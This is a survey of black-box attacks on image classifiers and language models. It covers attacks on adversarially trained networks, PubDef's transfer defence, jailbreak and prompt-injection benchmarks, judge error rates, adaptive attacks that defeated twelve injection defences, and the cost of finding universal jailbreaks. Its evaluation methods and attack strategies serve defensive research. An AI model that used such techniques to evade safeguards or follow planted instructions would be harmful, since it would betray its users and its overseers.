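- One who owns a surrogate and sends a transferred image before starting to search, as in Hybrid-Square.
- One who adapts the search to the defence, by averaging answers or by changing direction.
- One who receives the scores of only a few classes, for whom the best attack may be a label-only one.

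An evaluator can cover most of these cases without running all 59 attacks in BlackboxBench. They could try a transferred image, then run Square Attack with its default settings, a version of it adapted to the defence, and RayS, and count an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. The query total should include all four, because an attacker who doesn't know which one will work also spends queries on the ones that fail.

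## 2023 to 2025: adversarially trained models under black-box attack

Wrappers and detectors don't make the underlying model more robust. A provider can instead deploy a model trained to withstand white-box attacks. In principle this protects against black-box attacks too, because a white-box attacker can send any image that a black-box attacker can. If a model's true robust accuracy at a given ε is 60%, no black-box attack with the same ε can push its accuracy below 60%. But a provider can't infer from this lower bound how much higher the model's accuracy will stay under black-box attack, or whether the model with the best white-box score is also the best choice against black-box attackers.

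### How adversarial training works and what it costs

To approximate the min-max objective that Madry's group introduced in 2017, training nests one search inside another:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. For each image, start from a random point within ε of it and take several steps that raise the current network's loss, x ← x + α·sign(∇L). After each step, clip the result back into the budget.
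3. Compute the loss on the altered images, with the original labels, and change the network's parameters to lower it.
4. Go on to the next batch. The altered images are always new, so they target the weaknesses that the network has at that moment.

Step 2 approximates the "max" in the min-max objective, and step 3 carries out the "min". The inner search can miss the worst change, so the method doesn't guarantee robustness. It is appealing for black-box security because it doesn't depend on how an attacker finds a change. If the network correctly classifies every image within the budget, attacks based on gradient estimates, random search and transferred images all fail.

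Adversarial training takes more computing time, since ten inner steps mean about eleven gradient calculations per update instead of one. It also lowers clean accuracy, because the network can no longer rely on patterns that predict the label well in ordinary images but that a small change can reverse. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) lists 63.0% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 80.4% for an undefended one. On CIFAR-10 the figures are 85.3% and 96.3%. By comparison, random input noise lowered ImageNet accuracy by about 2 points in Qin and colleagues' tests, and AAA does not lower accuracy.

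Djilani and colleagues argue that very large models and heavy data augmentation have since removed this loss of clean accuracy. Their figures for one such model, a Swin-L, imply a clean accuracy of about 80%. That matches the undefended ResNet-50, but the Swin-L has nearly eight times as many parameters, and an undefended network of that size would be more accurate.

### Thirteen attacks on one network

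Most developers of black-box attacks had tested them on undefended models. Djilani and colleagues therefore began by comparing a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. They ran nine transfer attacks and four query attacks on RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet test images, with an ε of 4/255.

Two of the query attacks, Square Attack and the label-only SignFlip, use only the target's outputs and were limited to 1,000 queries per image. The other two also use surrogates. BASES builds an adversarial example against a weighted group of ten public models, tries it on the target and adjusts the weights based on the output. TREMBA trains a generator network on surrogates to turn short codes into perturbations, then queries the target to search for a code whose perturbation fools it. All the surrogates in this first test had standard training.

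The table gives attack success rates for some of the attacks.

| Attack | Standard, 4/255 | Adversarially trained, 4/255 | Standard, 16/255 | Adversarially trained, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum attack (transfer) | 57.77% | 1.53% | 88.79% | 10.52% |
| TI-FGSM (transfer, smoothed gradients) | 43.59% | 2.30% | 83.53% | 15.61% |
| LGV (transfer, many versions of one surrogate) | 90.11% | 1.33% | 99.66% | 15.16% |
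| BASES (surrogates and queries) | 81.08% | 2.83% | 99.56% | 13.76% |
| TREMBA (surrogates and queries) | 89.56% | 3.56% | 99.84% | 32.67% |
| Square Attack (queries only) | 79.04% | 16.06% | – | see below |

LGV's success rate depends a little on the surrogate. Against the standard model, it was 90.11% with a WideResNet-50-2 surrogate and 87.39% with a larger one. Against adversarially trained ResNets, it stayed between 1.33% and 2.92%.

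The first version of the paper, from December 2024, left out Square Attack and SignFlip and reported that every attack stayed below 4% on the adversarially trained model. The revised version adds both, and Square Attack reaches 16.06%, more than four times the earlier maximum. All the attacks in the first version started from standard surrogates, and this greatly affected the results.

Adversarial training still helps a lot against Square Attack, even after subtracting the loss in clean accuracy. Djilani and colleagues define attack success rate over all inputs, but their AutoAttack figures fit a rate over correctly classified images only. On that reading, an adversarially trained model with 63% clean accuracy is still about 53% accurate under attack, while a standard model with 76% clean accuracy falls to about 16%. The standard model is 13 points better on ordinary images and 37 points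 worse on attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes overall unless more than about a quarter of incoming images are attacks. This favours the standard model for a plant-identification app, but accuracy under attack matters more for a content filter.

Sitawarin and colleagues also ran Square Attack with 1,000 queries on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, apparently the same one. Its accuracy fell from 63.0% to 57.6%, an ASR of only 8.6%. The two groups' results nearly agree for undefended ResNet-50s, at 78% and 79%, but differ by a factor of two on the trained model, possibly because of details such as the size of the first squares. Small gaps between results are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

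### Larger budgets

Djilani and colleagues conclude that the robustness of adversarially trained models doesn't collapse even at an ε of 16/255, four times the limit RobustBench uses to score ImageNet models. The transfer attacks support this conclusion, since none of those in the table had a success rate above 16% on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Running five times as many steps raised the success rate by at most about 3 percentage points.

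TREMBA's results give less support to Djilani and colleagues' claim that extra queries have a negligible effect. Doubling the query budget raised the attack's success rate from 32.67% to 37.79%, so it had not levelled off at the smaller budget.

The paper contradicts itself on Square Attack. One passage reports that the attack reached 79% at 16/255 with twice the queries, apparently on the adversarially trained model, but another reports that only TREMBA exceeded 30%. The 79% is suspiciously close to the 79.04% for the standard model at 4/255. If it is correct, the adversarially trained model's robustness collapses at the larger budget, and the transfer attacks failed to reveal it.

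### Whether the white-box ranking carries over

Djilani and colleagues then attacked nine models from RobustBench. Three are ResNets that Hadi Salman's group trained in 2020 with plain adversarial training. Four are much larger models from Liu, Dong and colleagues, who added large-scale pretraining, heavy augmentation and weight averaging. The other two are an ensemble by Bai and colleagues and a small vision transformer with a modified first stage. The surrogates again had standard training, and ε was 4/255.

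| Model (leaderboard rank) | AutoAttack, white-box | Square Attack | DI-FGSM (transfer) | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (21) | 50.53% | 20.58% | 1.41% | 2.36% |
| ResNet-50 (18) | 43.84% | 16.05% | 2.20% | 2.83% |
| WideResNet-50-2 (17) | 42.87% | 15.09% | 1.99% | 2.35% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem (12) | 34.76% | – | 1.41% | 1.55% |
| ConvNeXt-B (7) | 28.01% | 8.90% | 0.90% | 1.38% |
| Swin-B (5) | 27.14% | 8.71% | 0.63% | 0.96% |
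| ConvNeXt-L (3) | 25.95% | 8.56% | 0.74% | 1.16% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L + Swin-L ensemble (2) | 25.48% | – | 2.65% | 4.77% |
| Swin-L (1) | 25.98% | 8.65% | 0.85% | 1.26% |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. This holds for large differences in robustness. AutoAttack's success rate falls from 43–51% on the ResNets to 26–28% on the four large models, and Square Attack's falls from 15–21% to about 9%. Square Attack succeeds roughly a third as often as AutoAttack on both groups. A better black-box attack, or Square Attack with its usual 10,000 queries, might also break some of the images that only AutoAttack broke.

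The proxy fails for small differences. Square Attack's results on the four large models lie within 0.34 points of each other, while a sample of this size has a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The paper reports much smaller error margins, but they only cover the variation between three random seeds. The transfer results are too low to rank the models. ResNet-18, the weakest model on the leaderboard, even beats ResNet-50 against most transfer attacks, by only a few images.

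The paper also calls large data augmentation the best defence against black-box attacks. Results from its nine models can't establish this, because the models with the most augmentation also had more pretraining, and most of them were much larger and used newer designs.

### Why the second-ranked model did badly

The ensemble ranked second against AutoAttack, but it was less robust than the far older ResNets against seven of the attacks, including the momentum attack and BASES. It combines an adversarially trained network with a standard one to recover clean accuracy, and Djilani and colleagues suspect that the standard network causes the weakness. Examples built on standard surrogates easily fool other standard networks, so they probably mislead this one too, and its scores then count against the correct class.

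According to the paper, this pattern persists at larger budgets, but its tables only partly support this. At 8/255, the ensemble still did worse than all three ResNets against three attacks. One of these, BASES, succeeded on 6.73% of images against the ensemble and 5.09% to 5.33% against the ResNets. At 16/255, the ensemble did better than the ResNets against every attack in the tables. For example, the momentum attack succeeded on 6.23% of images against the ensemble and 10% to 12.4% against the ResNets. The ensemble was weaker than the four large models at every budget.

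### Surrogates with adversarial training

A real attacker can also use robust surrogates, since anyone can download the models on RobustBench. Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2 as the surrogate. For BASES and TREMBA, which use several surrogates, they added the Swin-B from the table above. Each cell below gives the success rate with standard surrogates, then with robust ones.

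| Target | DI-FGSM | GHOST | LGV | BASES | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 65.95% → 15.28% | 49.36% → 17.95% | 87.39% → 81.34% | 81.08% → 17.94% | 89.56% → 67.54% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 1.51% → 13.83% | 1.13% → 14.15% | 2.17% → 2.78% | 2.36% → 11.95% | 4.06% → 10.58% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.92% → 9.74% | 0.48% → 9.23% | 1.05% → 1.60% | 1.16% → 12.02% | 1.47% → 4.94% |
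| ConvNeXtV2-L + Swin-L ensemble | 2.79% → 7.07% | 1.70% → 6.69% | 2.57% → 4.90% | 4.77% → 11.77% | 2.94% → 5.33% |
| Swin-L | 0.88% → 8.72% | 0.53% → 8.16% | 1.10% → 1.57% | 1.26% → 12.55% | 1.25% → 4.40% |

Robust surrogates raised success rates on the robust targets by 6.42 points on average and lowered them on the standard target by 35.19 points. To find out why, Djilani and colleagues compared the gradients of surrogates and targets on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of standard ones, even when the two networks had very different designs. An attack on a standard surrogate mostly exploits fragile patterns that adversarial training has removed from the robust target. A robust surrogate lacks those patterns too, so an attack on it has to exploit others, which more often work on both networks.

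LGV is an exception, but it supports this explanation. It retrains its surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking, and when Djilani and colleagues tested ten of the resulting networks with AutoAttack, none had any robust accuracy left. The networks in GHOST, which randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections without retraining it, kept an average robust accuracy of 51.54%. LGV's surrogate was no longer robust, so the attack still worked well on the standard target and poorly on the robust ones.

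BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55% on Swin-L, perhaps partly because the same group had trained both Swin-L and the added Swin-B with the same method. But GHOST, which used only the WideResNet, also rose, from 0.53% to 8.16%.

A test that uses only standard surrogates can therefore underestimate the danger to an adversarially trained model by a factor of ten, and it can also rank models in the wrong order. The ensemble was the weakest of the three top models against all eleven attacks in this comparison when the attacks used standard surrogates, but the strongest against eight of them when they used robust surrogates.

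It is just as easy to overestimate a standard model's robustness by testing it only with adversarially trained surrogates. In 2020, Dong and colleagues built their CIFAR-10 examples on an adversarially trained network, and the undefended network looked robust against them. Most wrappers protect a standard model, so a developer who tested one only with robust surrogates would overestimate its robustness. An evaluator should use both standard and robust surrogates and count an image as broken if either attack succeeds.

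Djilani and colleagues doubt that robust surrogates are a good way to adapt an attack, because attacks built with them succeed at most 12.55% of the time on Swin-L and work poorly against standard models. But an attacker who can submit two images can make one with each kind of surrogate. Only an attacker limited to a single attempt has to guess how the target was trained, and a provider can make that harder by not disclosing its training method.

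With a robust surrogate, the momentum attack fooled Swin-L on 8.94% of images without any queries, about the same rate as Square Attack achieved with 1,000. BASES outperformed both with only 20 rounds of adjustment. A paper that tests an adversarially trained model with Square Attack alone would miss the strongest black-box attack on it.

### PubDef: training against public models

Sitawarin and colleagues argue that white-box training defends against an attacker who rarely exists and involves a trade-off that few providers will accept. They assume a less demanding attack, in which the attacker downloads any public model for the same task, builds an adversarial example on it, and transfers that example to the target. This attacker can't train or fine-tune a network, and can't search by sending many queries. In Sitawarin and colleagues' conference slides, the attacker queries the target only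 once. The provider relies on secret weights to stop white-box attacks and on detectors or randomness to stop query attacks, so the model itself only has to resist transfer attacks.

This attacker has a finite list of options, each a pair of a public model and an attack algorithm. Sitawarin and colleagues treat the choice as a game. In a first version, the defender trains four networks, each against examples from a different public model, and picks one at random. If both sides play optimally, the defender's accuracy is 73.0%. A single network trained on all four kinds of example did much better, with at least 90.4% against each. PubDef trains such a network by minimising

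E [ L(θ; x, y) + Σ_i π_i · L(θ; x_i, y) ],

where x_i is the image altered by option i and π_i the weight of that option. In many cases it was enough to draw one option at random at each step.

This defence trains the network to resist a short list of prepared changes that don't depend on θ, whereas Madry's method trains it to resist every change within ε, recomputed as the network changes. The provider can generate the prepared changes once, so 50 epochs take about half as long as with adversarial training. The approach revives ensemble adversarial training from 2017, with stronger attacks and better-chosen source models.

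Sitawarin and colleagues sort public models into four groups: standard, adversarially trained under ℓ∞, adversarially trained under ℓ2, and trained to cope with corruptions such as blur. They take one source model from each group, except on ImageNet, where they use three in total because suitable ℓ2 models were hard to find. They then test the resulting defence against all 264 combinations of 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms, and report its accuracy under the most successful combination.

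| Model | Clean accuracy | Strongest transfer attack | Square Attack, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| ImageNet: adversarially trained | 63.0% | 36.2% | 57.6% |
| ImageNet: PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% | 32.3% |
| CIFAR-10: undefended | 96.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10: adversarially trained | 85.3% | 68.8% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10: PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 8.8% |

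(The abstract gives 62% for ImageNet, from a version with a slightly different training loss.)

### The 36% baseline

The claim that PubDef beats every earlier defence on ImageNet by 26 points depends on the adversarially trained model's 36.2% accuracy, which is probably much too low for a transfer attack. That model is the ResNet-50 from Salman's group, and Sitawarin and colleagues also list a ResNet-50 from that group among the attacker's 24 public models. If the two are the same network and they didn't exclude it when attacking that model, the attacker had the target's own weights. The model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 34.96%, almost the same as the 36.2%, which suggests that this happened.

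The same problem seems to affect CIFAR-100, where the baseline also appears in the attacker's list. Without such an overlap, the attack would have been far weaker. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, robust surrogates succeeded at most about 14% of the time against the less robust ResNet-18. At that rate, the ResNet-50 would keep about 54% accuracy, and PubDef's lead would shrink from 27 points to 9. An attacker can download this particular model, but a provider that trained its own network by the same method and kept the weights secret wouldn't face that attack.

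Sitawarin and colleagues also compared only models with the same architecture. This isolates the effect of the training method, but it doesn't support a claim about all earlier defences. The Swin-L in the table of nine models has a robust accuracy of 59.56% against an attacker who has its weights. That is only 3 points below the accuracy of PubDef's ResNet-50 against an attacker without access to the model's weights. The smaller Swin-B was already public and was one of the attacker's source models.

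The CIFAR-10 result is more convincing because the adversarially trained baseline isn't on the attacker's list, and PubDef leads by 19.8 points while losing almost no clean accuracy.

### How far PubDef's protection reaches

PubDef also protects against many attacks it wasn't trained on. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% against the attacks used in training and 88.6% across all 264 attacks. The drop was larger on ImageNet, from 70.6% to 63.0%. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples from different public models are similar enough for a few to represent the rest in training.

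The public models don't all resemble one another, though. When the defence was trained without a corruption-trained source, its CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest attack fell to 56.9%. Without an ℓ2 source it fell to 60.1%, and both figures are below those for ordinary adversarial training. The defence thus depends on knowing every important kind of public model in advance, and a new kind could appear after the provider has finished training. The 264 combinations also weren't entirely new to the defender, because Sitawarin and colleagues tested their first choice of sources against all the public models and then replaced one source each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

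The reported accuracies also apply only to an attacker who uses the same combination for every image. An attacker who can send several images, each built on a different public model, would succeed if any of them worked.

Attackers who have more than public models do much better against PubDef. A white-box attack reduces its accuracy to 0%, which would put it in last place on RobustBench. White-box rank is therefore little use for judging a model trained for a different attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-financed attacker could also collect images, have the target label them and train a private surrogate, as Papernot and colleagues did in 2016. Even when PubDef returns only labels, it is less robust than an adversarially trained model. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJumpAttack needed an average change of about 12 brightness steps to fool PubDef and 39 to fool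 the adversarially trained model.

The layers in this arrangement stop different attacks, so they mostly can't cover for one another, although the slides call it a "Swiss cheese" model, in which each layer covers the holes in the next. On CIFAR-10, if the detector fails, PubDef is nearly as vulnerable to query attacks as an undefended model. Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that detectors can be broken.

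Sitawarin and colleagues did test PubDef combined with one other defence, the random input noise of Qin and colleagues. At a noise strength of 0.02, PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack with 1,000 queries was 79.8%, and that of the adversarially trained model with the same noise was 78.9%. The noise also lowered PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, and its lead over the adversarially trained model on clean images shrank from 10.8 points to 3.9. An attacker can remove much of the noise's effect by averaging the answers to repeated queries. Without noise, the adversarially trained model's accuracy under the same attack was 67.3%, and PubDef's was 8.8%.

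## 2023 to 2026: the same questions for language models

Providers of chat models are in much the same position as owners of image classifiers behind an online service, and developers have proposed filters, random noise and special training as defences. The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to write harmful content that it should refuse to write. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads for a user, such as an email, to make the model act against that user.

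### What changes when the target writes text

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that robustness has become harder to define, to achieve and to measure than it was for image classifiers. The perturbation budget ε made sense for images because the right answer depends on the input, and an attacker who replaces a cat with a dog hasn't fooled anyone. A chat model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb whatever the prompt looks like, so there is no original prompt that the attacker has to stay close to. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, define a jailbreak for a harmful goal G as any prompt P, of any length, for which

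JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True.

Without a norm, nobody can plot accuracy against ε or say two attackers had the same budget. The definition also includes trivial cases, such as asking the model to repeat harmful text the user supplied.

The judge in the formula is a person or, far more often, another language model. Whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether an image classifier's label is correct. Rando and colleagues note that people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work.

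Automated attacks are also weaker on text. Projected gradient descent finds bad cases for image classifiers better than any human could, but text consists of separate words, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. People still find jailbreaks that automated searches miss, so a failed automated attack is weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

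Providers can change a model without telling anyone. Chao and colleagues found that a well-known jailbreak template from a public website worked for 90% of harmful requests on Vicuna, an open model, and for none on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They suspect that OpenAI had patched its models against the template. A test of the same service a year earlier might have had a very different result, and nobody could repeat it now.

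Rando and colleagues also discuss the view that the problem has become easier because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They also respond to the claim that newer models are harder to attack, saying this may be true of typical attacks but is hardly true of the worst ones.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

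Two benchmarks from early 2024 were meant to do for jailbreaks what RobustBench had done for images. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers, with few attacks in common. It also found that answer length alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge only searched for certain phrases. No standard length existed, so rates from different papers were not comparable.

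| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviours | 510, of which 110 involve images | 100 |
| Attack methods at launch | 18 | 4 |
| Answer length | 512 tokens | 150 tokens by default |
| Judge | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B; hashes for copyrighted text | Llama 3 70B with a special prompt |
| Main kind of defence | Training of the model itself | Wrappers around the model |
| Ranking | Average success rate over attacks | Separate rate for each attack, model and defence |

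HarmBench divides its behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for the final test, and developers may not tune an attack or a defence on the test part. It includes white-box, black-box and transfer attacks, as well as jailbreaks written by people. An attack succeeds if the model clearly attempts what was asked, even if, say, the malicious code it writes has errors, so the success rate measures compliance rather than skill.

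Mazeika and colleagues ran the attacks on 33 models and found that every model was weak against at least one attack. Their ranking by average hides this, as the ranking at NIPS 2017 did. They also presented a form of adversarial training that uses one automated search. That search succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B. But the gain was smaller against attacks that work differently, and Llama 2 7B still did better on average over all attacks.

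JailbreakBench stores the prompts, answers and judge's verdicts for each submitted attack so that others can check them. Submitters state whether the attack is white-box, black-box or transferred from another model. Developers submit defences as code, which may not use the benchmark's judge. Chao and colleagues added 100 harmless requests on the same topics to catch defences that refuse everything, and they flag any defence that refuses more than 90% of these requests. That limit is generous, since without any added defence Llama 2 refused over 60% of them and Vicuna refused 9%.

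Chao and colleagues produced the published defence scores with an easy test, in which they attacked each undefended model and then sent the same prompts to the defended version. One of the attacks was a random search that Andriushchenko and Croce, two of Square Attack's developers, had helped design. Without a defence, it succeeded on 89% of behaviours with Vicuna and 90% with Llama 2. The SmoothLLM defence makes ten randomly altered copies of each prompt, much like the noise defences for images. With SmoothLLM switched on, the same prompts still worked on 68% of behaviours with Vicuna but on none with Llama 2. An attacker who had searched against SmoothLLM directly might have done better, and Chao and colleagues say that such scores are only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve.

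Similar caution applies to the benchmark's query counts. The random search averaged 25 queries on Llama 2, but this excludes the queries used to prepare its template and starting point.

### When the judge is wrong

If S is the true success rate, m the share of successes that the judge misses and w the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

R = S · (1 − m) + (1 − S) · w.

Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts and 5 succeed. A judge that catches every success but also wrongly flags 5% of the 95 failures adds 4.75 false successes, so the reported attack success rate is about 10% instead of 5%. If 50 attempts had succeeded, the same judge would give 52.5%. The error hardly matters for a weak defence, but it can double the reported success rate against a strong one.

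It can also make an ineffective defence appear to work. Suppose a defence stops none of the 5 successful attempts but replaces every other answer with a fixed refusal that the judge never misreads. The reported rate falls from about 10% to 5%, so the defence seems to have halved the risk.

Rando and colleagues warn of another way a defence benefits from resembling the judge. Suppose 40 attempts truly succeed and the judge detects 36 of them. If the developer uses the same model as an output filter, it blocks those 36 and lets the other 4 through. The judge misses these 4 again, so the reported success rate is zero.

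Real judges make larger errors than those in these examples. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, and compared six judges' verdicts with the labels.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Failures wrongly flagged | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
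| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3 70B (chosen) | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

If these error rates held elsewhere, an attack with 50 true successes in 100 attempts would score 78% with the phrase search and 24% with Llama Guard. But the rates depend on the kind of answer being judged. HarmBench's judge made many of its false alarms on the 100 harmless look-alikes, which don't occur in HarmBench itself. The chosen judge counted no successes for many pairs of model and defence, so it must almost never misclassify a plain refusal as a jailbreak. A researcher therefore can't use these rates to correct a published score and needs people to check a sample of answers from that test.

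Small samples add further uncertainty. With 100 behaviours, a measured rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, and a rate of 10% has a margin of about 6. A fall from 10% to 5% may therefore be due to chance, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### Twelve defences re-tested

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues repeated for language models what Tramèr and colleagues had done for image defences in 2020. They attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

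Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences with gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning (in which an attacking model learns from the scores of its attempts), automated search and human testers. For comparison, they also give results for fixed prompts from earlier work, which they consider too weak a test. The table shows results for seven of the defences on AgentDojo, a simulated office in which a model handles email, calendars and travel bookings for a user. An attack succeeds if the model carries out a planted instruction. A program checks this directly, so errors by a judge have little effect on the results.

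| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Fixed prompts (Gemini) | Automated search (Gemini) | Automated search (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting: marks which text to trust | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching: repeats the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI: detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard: detector | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
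| PIGuard: detector | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor: Google's commercial detector | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON: runs the model twice and compares its actions | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, had a reported success rate of 2%, and the search raised it to 96%. Automated attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a protective instruction to the prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model on known attacks. They also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ, another trained defence. Against Data Sentinel, which uses a hidden test question, Nasr and colleagues made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence.

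Fixed attack prompts failed every time on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. A developer who tested only with these prompts could have reported a 0% attack success rate for a useless defence.

The table doesn't quite support the paper's statement that prompt-based defences add no robustness. Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, chance would not easily explain a drop that large, though single runs of the search also vary a lot. PIGuard was the most resistant of the seven defences on Gemini, but the model completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

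Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attackers ample computing power and let those facing detectors see the confidence scores. They wanted to find out whether a defence holds at all, and left the question of what resources are needed to break it to others. Even without knowledge of the defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 95% with that knowledge. The search also needed few queries when it succeeded. The median number to a first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence, counting only scenarios in which it succeeded within 800 queries.

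The selection of defences also limits the result. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attack can't succeed against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems can handle fewer kinds of task, but the failure of these 12 defences is little evidence of how secure they are.

### How much of the work people did

More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues list human attacks for eight of the 12 defences in one table, but they say in an appendix that the contest covered five. The results for the other four came from automated attacks alone, and most of the headline rates don't depend on human attacks.

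People were still the stronger attackers. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search had tried, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

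The contest also produced some evidence in the defenders' favour that the headline figures omit. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON, so a success took roughly 28 times as many tries with the defence. But rates per submission are a poor measure, because the contest rewarded short prompts and people who had succeeded kept submitting shorter versions. This may explain why Spotlighting seemed to raise the rate from 28.8% to 43.7% on a task with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

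### Layered classifiers and bounty programmes

Large providers don't rely on a single wrapper. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes classifiers that guard a chat model and reports on "thousands of hours" of red teaming, in which people try to break a system on its developer's behalf. The paper counts an answer as harmful help only if it covers a minimum number of topics from a list of what a full answer would include. This is far stricter than HarmBench's rule that a clear attempt is enough, so the same answers would give a lower attack success rate under the paper's rule.

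*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four versions of the system. The oldest has one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The next has a single classifier that reads both together, and the third uses two stages. The fourth, meant for everyday use, starts with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal signals, and then uses a stronger combination of classifiers. This saves computation because the stronger classifiers don't have to examine every conversation.

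The main measure is the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand red-teaming queries. This is a sensible way to compare campaigns of different sizes, but the result depends on which queries are counted. The calculation includes only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the programme for something else. Suppose 100 people send 200 queries each and find 10 vulnerabilities. If a strict classifier refuses more than 5% of everyone's queries, the rate is 10 in 20,000, or 0.5 per thousand. If a more lenient classifier refuses more than 5% of queries for only half of the people, the rate is 10 in 10,000, or 1.0 per thousand. The strict system then looks twice as robust, even though the same number of vulnerabilities was found in each.

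Hours and query counts are also poor measures of the searchers' skill. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, a few skilled people did much better than the rest, and beginners may find less in a thousand hours than an expert finds in ten. Still, a bounty programme tests a complete system against people who adapt to it and have money to gain, which neither HarmBench nor JailbreakBench does.

The drawbacks of a defence are easier to measure than its benefits. SmoothLLM's ten copies require about ten times the computing for each prompt, while MELON roughly doubles the computing by running a second time. The detectors in AgentDojo lowered Gemini's task completion rate by 2 to 35 percentage points. A provider with millions of harmless users could hardly accept a 35-point drop, so layered systems have to refuse very few ordinary requests.

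### What outsiders can check in late 2026

Anyone can repeat JailbreakBench's results on Vicuna and Llama 2, because the prompts, the models and the judge are public. Its results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 depend on services that may have changed. Researchers could rerun much of Nasr and colleagues' search on open models, but the trained attacker starts from a private model, and nobody can repeat the contest with the same people. Bounty results are the hardest to check, because only the provider has the classifiers, the queries and the list of participants. Rando and colleagues accept that complex, partly secret systems protect users, but warn that the secrecy prevents rigorous tests.

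The two benchmarks from 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, show signs of age. The *HarmBench* record on ecosyste.ms dates the last code change to August 2024, but the index last checked a week later, so work may have continued. Nasr and colleagues still used HarmBench's behaviours to test jailbreak defences in 2025. JailbreakBench's website is labelled "v0" and invites submissions. AIMS's *JailbreakBench* page, part of a Stanford collection of test results, lists the benchmark as saturated, which usually means it no longer separates good systems from better ones.

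No single benchmark has replaced them. Beijing-AISI's *Jailbreak Attack Results Leaderboard* lets readers sort results by model, attack or defence. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turns published attacks into modules that run in the same test program, and reports a rate for each attack on each model instead of one average. Using the same program removes many accidental differences between papers, but the published attacks are still not adapted to new defences.

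The research non-profit FAR.AI ran the most direct test of deployed systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical or cyber attacks. FAR.AI combined known techniques automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It cost $58 to break Grok 4.5 across all fields and under $300 to break Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

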